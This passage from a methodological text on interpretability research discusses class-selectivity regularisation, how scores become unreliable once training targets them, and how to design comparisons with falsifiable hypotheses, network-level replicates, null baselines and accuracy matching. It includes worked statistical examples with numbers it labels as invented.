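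A network could also satisfy the penalty by rotating its axes, which would lower the index without removing the selectivity. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos compared layers using a method unaffected by rotations and other invertible linear changes. Networks trained with the penalty differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so their layers had changed in more than their axes. The researchers also searched each layer for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In those layers, the network may have spread much of its selectivity over several units, as the rotation hypothesis predicts.

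These experiments are strong evidence that good classifiers don't need class-selective units. They don't show that the less selective networks are harder to understand, because Leavitt and Morcos didn't measure that.

### When training rewards the score

The selectivity index also shows why a score becomes weaker evidence once it is a training target. Suppose a unit is always active, with a mean activation of 1.2 for its preferred class and 0.8 for the others. Training could raise its index from 0.2 to 0.5 in two ways.

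| Change | m₁ | m₂ | SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The unit separates the classes better | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Every activation falls by 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If a unit's activations all fall by the same amount but stay positive, the unit can distinguish exactly what it could before, and the next layer can cancel the fall by adjusting a constant. The loss rewards this fall as much as a change in what the unit distinguishes. Optimisation will produce whichever is easier, so a researcher can no longer tell from a higher index which one happened.

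Any score that measures interpretability imperfectly can become less reliable when networks are trained to improve it. In networks trained only to classify, the score and interpretability may rise and fall together, because training does not reward raising the score alone. Training on the score does reward this, and the more weight the score is given, the more training favours changes that raise it without improving interpretability. The same can happen without a gradient. A researcher who tries fifty regularisers and keeps the one with the highest detector count has also optimised for the count, including its errors.

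A score that the training rewarded still shows that the training achieved its immediate aim. After concept whitening, pictures of beds have high values on the "bed" axis. Showing that the axis represents only beds requires a measure that the training didn't reward and that has different weaknesses. The criteria used in concept whitening summarised each map in one number, and Mahinpei and colleagues found the leak by using the whole map. For the part filters, measuring the maps before the mask is applied would provide such a check.

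The clarity of feature visualisations, which are synthetic images of what a unit responds to, would be a poor choice for this second measure. The images can become clearer just because the image generation works better, as the results for adversarially robust networks suggested. Geirhos and colleagues also showed in 2023 that feature visualisations can be unreliable.

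## Designing a comparison that can separate a real change from an artefact

Suppose a team believes its new regulariser, an extra term in the training loss, makes a middle layer of a ResNet-50 more interpretable. The term uses no concept labels and does not reward any interpretability score. Training one network with it and publishing the twenty channels with the most striking example images would provide only weak evidence. An ordinary ResNet-50 also has such channels, so the pictures would look much the same if the regulariser had no effect.

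### A claim that could turn out to be false

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) blame many misleading results in the field on a lack of hypotheses that an experiment could contradict. They strengthen one hypothesis step by step.

| Strength | Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work | "Foundation" is too vague to predict anything |
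| Weak | If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist | Some would exist by chance, and the hypothesis gives no baseline |
| Average | If the best accuracy requires selectivity, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy | Names an experiment and its expected result |
| Strong | The loss should grow with a neuron's selectivity and affect images that contain its feature. If networks rely on combinations of neurons instead, removing a combined direction should do more damage | Two explanations predict different results |

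The team's belief is on the first level, because "more interpretable" has several meanings. The twenty channels would only bring it to the second. A strong version could be that the regulariser moves concepts onto single channels. The layer should then have more unique detectors, while linear probes for the same concepts stay about as accurate as before. If the layer now encodes concepts more clearly in general, both the number of unique detectors and the probes' accuracy should rise. If neither changes, that would count against both explanations.

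*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies the same standard to later research. It finds that falsifiable hypotheses are more common in studies that intervene on a network, but that these hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable. One of its requirements is a clear criterion for success or failure, which the team should write down before training the networks it will compare.

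| Choice | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of "interpretable" | Single channels match labelled concepts | This is what the team thinks the regulariser changes |
| Layer | Output of block 10 of 16 | The claim concerns a middle layer |
| Units | All 1,024 channels | Leaving some out could favour one network |
| Concepts | Broden's objects and parts | Colours rarely reach the IoU cut-off, and people often reject texture labels |
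| Primary score | Unique detectors with an IoU above 0.04 | All the networks have the same width, so the counts are comparable |
| Smallest difference that matters | 5 detectors | A smaller gain would not persuade the team to use the regulariser |

Without these decisions, the team could try several layers, cut-offs and scores and report whichever favours the regulariser. If the regulariser had no effect and the team tested all 16 blocks at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 56%, assuming independent tests. The tests would not be fully independent in practice, but the same problem would arise.

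*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous case of this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper reproduces the effect with a language model whose weights are random. Some directions in the model's activations correlate with whether a film review is positive, at p < 0.05. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these results.

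The team can still examine other layers and scores, as long as it reports them as secondary results.

### Separately trained networks are the replicates

The claim is about a training method, so the team needs to know what would happen if someone trained the network again. Two runs of the same recipe differ in their starting weights and the order of the training images. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training recipes for a language model, calls the resulting variation between runs the noise floor and measures it by changing only the random seed. In that study, the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling variation, which is the only uncertainty a single run can show.

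Suppose the team trains five networks without the regulariser and five with it, and counts the unique detectors in each. These numbers are invented.

| | Unique detectors | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the regulariser | 41, 44, 39, 46, 40 | 42.0 | 8.5 |
| With the regulariser | 45, 43, 49, 42, 46 | 45.0 | 7.5 |

The means differ by 3.0. The standard error of this difference is

√(8.5/5 + 7.5/5) = 1.8.

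With ten networks in two groups, a 95% interval extends 2.31 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −1.1 to 7.1. It includes both zero and the difference of five detectors that the team considers worthwhile, so the experiment can't show that the regulariser works or that it makes no useful difference.

This outcome is unsurprising with so few networks. If the true difference were 3 and the spread were as in the table, a study of this size would give a significant difference only about 30% of the time. With 15 networks in each group and the same means and variances, the interval would run from 0.9 to 5.1. That would be good evidence of an effect, though the effect might be too small to matter to the team.

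Training more networks takes a lot of compute, which may tempt researchers to treat the units as replicates instead. This requires a score for each unit, such as IoU, because the number of unique detectors describes a whole layer. Suppose the average IoU of the units in each network is a thousandth of that network's count above, so 0.041, 0.044 and so on. The averages still differ by 0.003. If single units have a standard deviation of 0.03, treating units as replicates gives a very different result from treating networks as replicates.

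| Replicates | Number in each group | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5,120 | 0.0006 | 0.0018 to 0.0042 |
| Networks | 5 | 0.0018 | −0.0011 to 0.0071 |

The 1,024 units of one network share the same starting weights and training run, so they are not independent tests of the regulariser. Treating them as independent puts the difference five standard errors from zero, which overstates the evidence. If the shared weights and training had no effect on the scores, the network averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.001. In the example it is nearly 0.003, and measuring more units in the same ten networks would not reduce the part of this variation that comes from training.

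Retraining the probe doesn't solve this problem either. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, trained each of their probes 50 times and calculated 99% confidence intervals. For predicting sentence length from GloVe word vectors, the AUC was 0.9475 ± 0.0005. All 50 probes used the same published vectors, so the narrow interval applies only to those vectors and doesn't show how the result would vary if GloVe were trained again. This suits their purpose of finding where these particular vectors store information. Similarly, someone choosing between two finished networks doesn't need to train more, because the claim is only about those two.

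The choice of seed can change which autoencoder scores best. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared variants of one type of autoencoder on 34 metrics, using three seeds. The same variant came first across all three seeds on only 9 metrics, five of which measure how well the autoencoder reproduces activations or preserves the model's output. According to the paper, three seeds give only imprecise estimates of the variance.

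The best seed is a poor summary of a regulariser's effect, because comparing the best runs (46 and 49 detectors in the example) would favour whichever method the team ran more often. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the best of several seeds in its main results on synthetic data, but its purpose is to show what an autoencoder can achieve. Across ten seeds in that paper, the choice of seed substantially affected how well even a single neuron detected a concept, though the general trends held.

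Using the same five seeds in both groups may not help much. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) points out that one seed can have very different effects under two methods. If the invented counts are listed in seed order, the differences are 4, −1, 10, −4 and 6, and their mean has a standard error of 2.5, compared with 1.8 without pairing. The paper also recommends redrawing the test images at random, with replacement, for each seed. This would show the team how much its result depends on the photographs in Broden. The spread between networks doesn't show this, because all ten are measured on the same photographs.

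Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that data sampling, hyperparameters and starting weights all markedly affect benchmark comparisons. If the team tuned the learning rate for the regularised networks but used a default for the others, the tuning could explain part of the difference. Both groups should therefore get the same number of tuning attempts.

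### A null baseline for each network

A difference that repeats across ten networks can still be an artefact. Leavitt and Morcos describe several heatmap methods that produced nearly the same picture after researchers had replaced all of a model's weights with random ones. An edge detector, which uses no model, often gave similar results. The heatmaps had looked convincing because they highlighted edges, which people find important.

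A null baseline is the score obtained when the claimed property is absent by construction. Each network needs its own baseline, because a change in the network or the method can raise the null score as well. The two tools mentioned earlier for translating a language model's activations into words illustrate this. The tuned lens adds a correction learned for each layer to the older logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* used both lenses to list the words most associated with vectors taken from the model's weights, and scored each list by the average similarity of its words. For the null baseline, the researchers shuffled the entries of each weight matrix. The table gives the results for three kinds of vector in a small model.

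| Source of the vectors | Lens | Real weights | Shuffled weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output (right singular vectors) | Logit | 0.116 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| | Tuned | 0.167 | 0.116 | 0.051 |
| MLP input columns | Logit | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| | Tuned | 0.156 | 0.126 | 0.030 |
| MLP output rows | Logit | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.011 |
| | Tuned | 0.163 | 0.153 | 0.010 |

For the MLP output rows, the tuned lens gives double the logit lens's score, but the score with shuffled weights (the null) rises by about as much. When each lens is compared with its own null, the tuned lens's margin is slightly smaller than the logit lens's. Using the logit lens's null of 0.069 for both would make the tuned lens's margin about 0.094, almost nine times the logit lens's. The paper concludes that the margin is consistently higher with the tuned lens, but its figures show this for only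 five of the eight kinds of vector tested.

The same could happen with the regulariser if it made a few strong concepts dominate the layer, because almost any mixture of channels might then match one of them. The team could test this by rotating each layer at random and counting again. Suppose the rotated layers have 9 unique detectors without the regulariser and 13 with it. The original counts of 42 and 45 would then be 33 and 32 above their nulls, and the apparent gain would be gone. The team should subtract each network's null from its score before calculating the interval from the ten results. Repeating the rotation makes the null more precise but doesn't add replicates.

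*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to build a null, including random rotations, and notes that they answer different questions. The four below suit this study, and the first is specific to labelled images.

| Null | What it preserves | What a high count would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the label masks between images | Activations, concept sizes and typical positions | Matches come from position, or from trying many labels |
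| Rotate the layer at random | All the information in the layer | Random axes match nearly as well as the channels |
| Randomise only block 10 | The trained earlier blocks | Earlier blocks already supply most of the matches |
| Randomise all the weights | The architecture | Matches need no training |

How the weights are randomised also matters. Heap and colleagues tested language models at their initial weights, and models in which they had redrawn each trained weight matrix at random with the same mean and variance. The redrawn models resembled the trained ones more closely on the autoencoder measures, perhaps because they kept the size of the trained weights. A regulariser often changes the size of the weights, so the team should redraw each network's weights using that network's own means and variances. It would then have to recalculate the averages that batch normalisation stores, which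 would no longer fit the redrawn network.

Secondary scores also need nulls. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, reports that probes were 94% accurate on a trained language model and 84% accurate on one with random weights. Another of its tests scored the random model higher than the trained model, so a rise on that test would be hard to interpret. For scores based on written descriptions, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) shuffles the descriptions among the features, which shows how well a description scores on a feature it wasn't written for. For the human forced-choice test, the null is accuracy without informative examples. Colin and colleagues measured this for two networks and found that it differed between them.

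A null can only reveal artefacts that survive the randomisation. If a measure overrates something that only trained networks have, the difference between the trained network's score and the null will also be too large.

### Matching accuracy, unit count and sparsity

The regulariser may also affect the score indirectly by changing other properties of the network. For example, if the regularised networks finish at 74% accuracy and the others at 76%, the regularised networks could score higher only because they learned more slowly. The Machine Interpretability Score of a ResNet-50 fell during training, which suggests that this is possible.

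The team can test this by training more networks without the regulariser, for few enough epochs that they also finish at 74%. These short runs are a better match than snapshots from the middle of a longer run, which would miss the drop in learning rate that most recipes include towards the end. If the short runs have as many unique detectors as the regularised ones, stopping early is a simpler way to get the same result.

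However, matching for accuracy changes what the comparison measures. The full-length comparison measures the regulariser's overall effect, including any that comes from slowing training, while the matched comparison tests whether it does anything that a shorter run would not. Both are reasonable, so the team should report both. It should not simply discard the networks whose accuracy doesn't match, because the remaining ones may be unusual in other ways.

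All ten layers have 1,024 channels, but the regulariser may switch some channels off. If only 900 are ever active in the regularised networks, the team could repeatedly draw 900 active channels from every network and count their unique detectors. A higher count would then mean more variety among the same number of active channels. The count over all 1,024 channels should remain the primary score, because losing 124 channels is also an effect of the regulariser.

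Sparsity can also make a unit's score incomparable with the others. If the regulariser leaves a unit with positive values at only 0.2% of positions and zero elsewhere, Network Dissection's threshold for the top 0.5% is zero. A program that includes values equal to the threshold would then mark every position as active, while one that requires higher values would mark 0.2%, so neither marks the intended 0.5%. The team should report how many units this affects in each group.

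Sparsity can distort description-based scores too. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found significantly lower scores when descriptions were tested only on random text than when the test included each feature's strongest examples. The learned features were active less often than the baselines, so random text is likely to underestimate them, according to the paper. To check for such effects, the team could compare units from the two groups that are active on about the same share of images. But if the regulariser makes units clearer by making them more selective, this comparison will hide part of a real improvement.

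### Held-out images and concepts

Network Dissection gives each unit the label with the highest IoU out of many, so that IoU is partly due to chance in which images were used. The team can reduce this effect by choosing the labels on one half of the images and calculating the IoU on the other. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend this separation for any evaluation of a unit's description. Concepts with only about ten images would have too few in each half, so the team should exclude them before seeing any scores.

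The team should choose the regulariser's strength using networks that don't enter the final comparison. Otherwise the luckiest runs would count twice, once in choosing the strength and again as evidence that the regulariser works.

To test whether the gain depends on the labels used for tuning, the team could choose the regulariser's strength using half the concepts and count detectors for the other half. Related concepts such as "horse" and "cow" should be in the same half, because a unit that detects one will often partly match the other. If the count rises by 6 on the tuning concepts and by 0 on the rest, the regulariser probably suits the tuning concepts specifically. A gain on both halves is more convincing, but both halves come from the same photographs, so it doesn't show that the gain extends to concepts nobody has labelled.

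### Reading the pattern of results

The primary and secondary scores together can separate explanations that one score would leave open. In the table below, "up" means that the 95% interval for the difference lies above zero, and "flat" means that it lies entirely within the range the team considers too small to matter. A non-significant result isn't enough to count as flat. With five networks per group and the spread in the example, the interval extends 4.1 detectors either way, so the observed difference would have to be smaller than 0.9 in either direction for the whole interval to fall between −5 and 5. With 15 per group, the difference would have to be smaller than 2.9.

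| Pattern | Likely explanation | Deciding check | What the check cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit matches up, probes flat | Concepts moved onto single channels | Compare the best combinations of channels in both groups, which should be equally good | Changes in concepts without labels |
| Probes up, unit matches flat | Concepts are easier to read but spread over several channels, or the probes use correlated concepts | Test the probes on images that break the correlations | That the classifier ignores the concept |
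| Automatic score up, human score flat | The scoring model favours these networks, or they fit a shortcut in the test | Score again with an unrelated model and with shuffled descriptions or examples | A bias that both scoring models share |
| Human score up, unit matches flat | Units became clearer for concepts outside the vocabulary, or wrong answers became easier to eliminate | Repeat the human test with uninformative examples | That people understand only the strongest activations |
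| Score and null up by the same amount | The measure responds to something other than the claimed property | Find what changed, such as sparsity, and match the networks on it | That matching also removes a real improvement |
| Score up at equal epochs, flat at equal accuracy | The regulariser slows training | Train without it for fewer epochs | That the two methods affect different units |
| Score up on tuning concepts, flat on the others | The team tuned the regulariser to its labels | Repeat with new networks and another division of the concepts | That the tuning concepts really did become clearer |

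The team predicted the first pattern. It would support the claim that more concepts have a channel of their own, but only if the probes could detect an improvement. If they were already 99% accurate before the change, their accuracy would stay flat even if the layer had come to encode the concepts more clearly. Using harder images or training the probes on fewer examples would lower their starting accuracy, so that an improvement could show.

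The third pattern can also arise when the automatic score covers all 1,024 channels but people see only a sample of them, because the regulariser may have improved channels outside that sample. Before looking for a bias in the scoring model, the team should recalculate the automatic score on only the channels that people saw. If that score is also flat, the disagreement came from the choice of channels.
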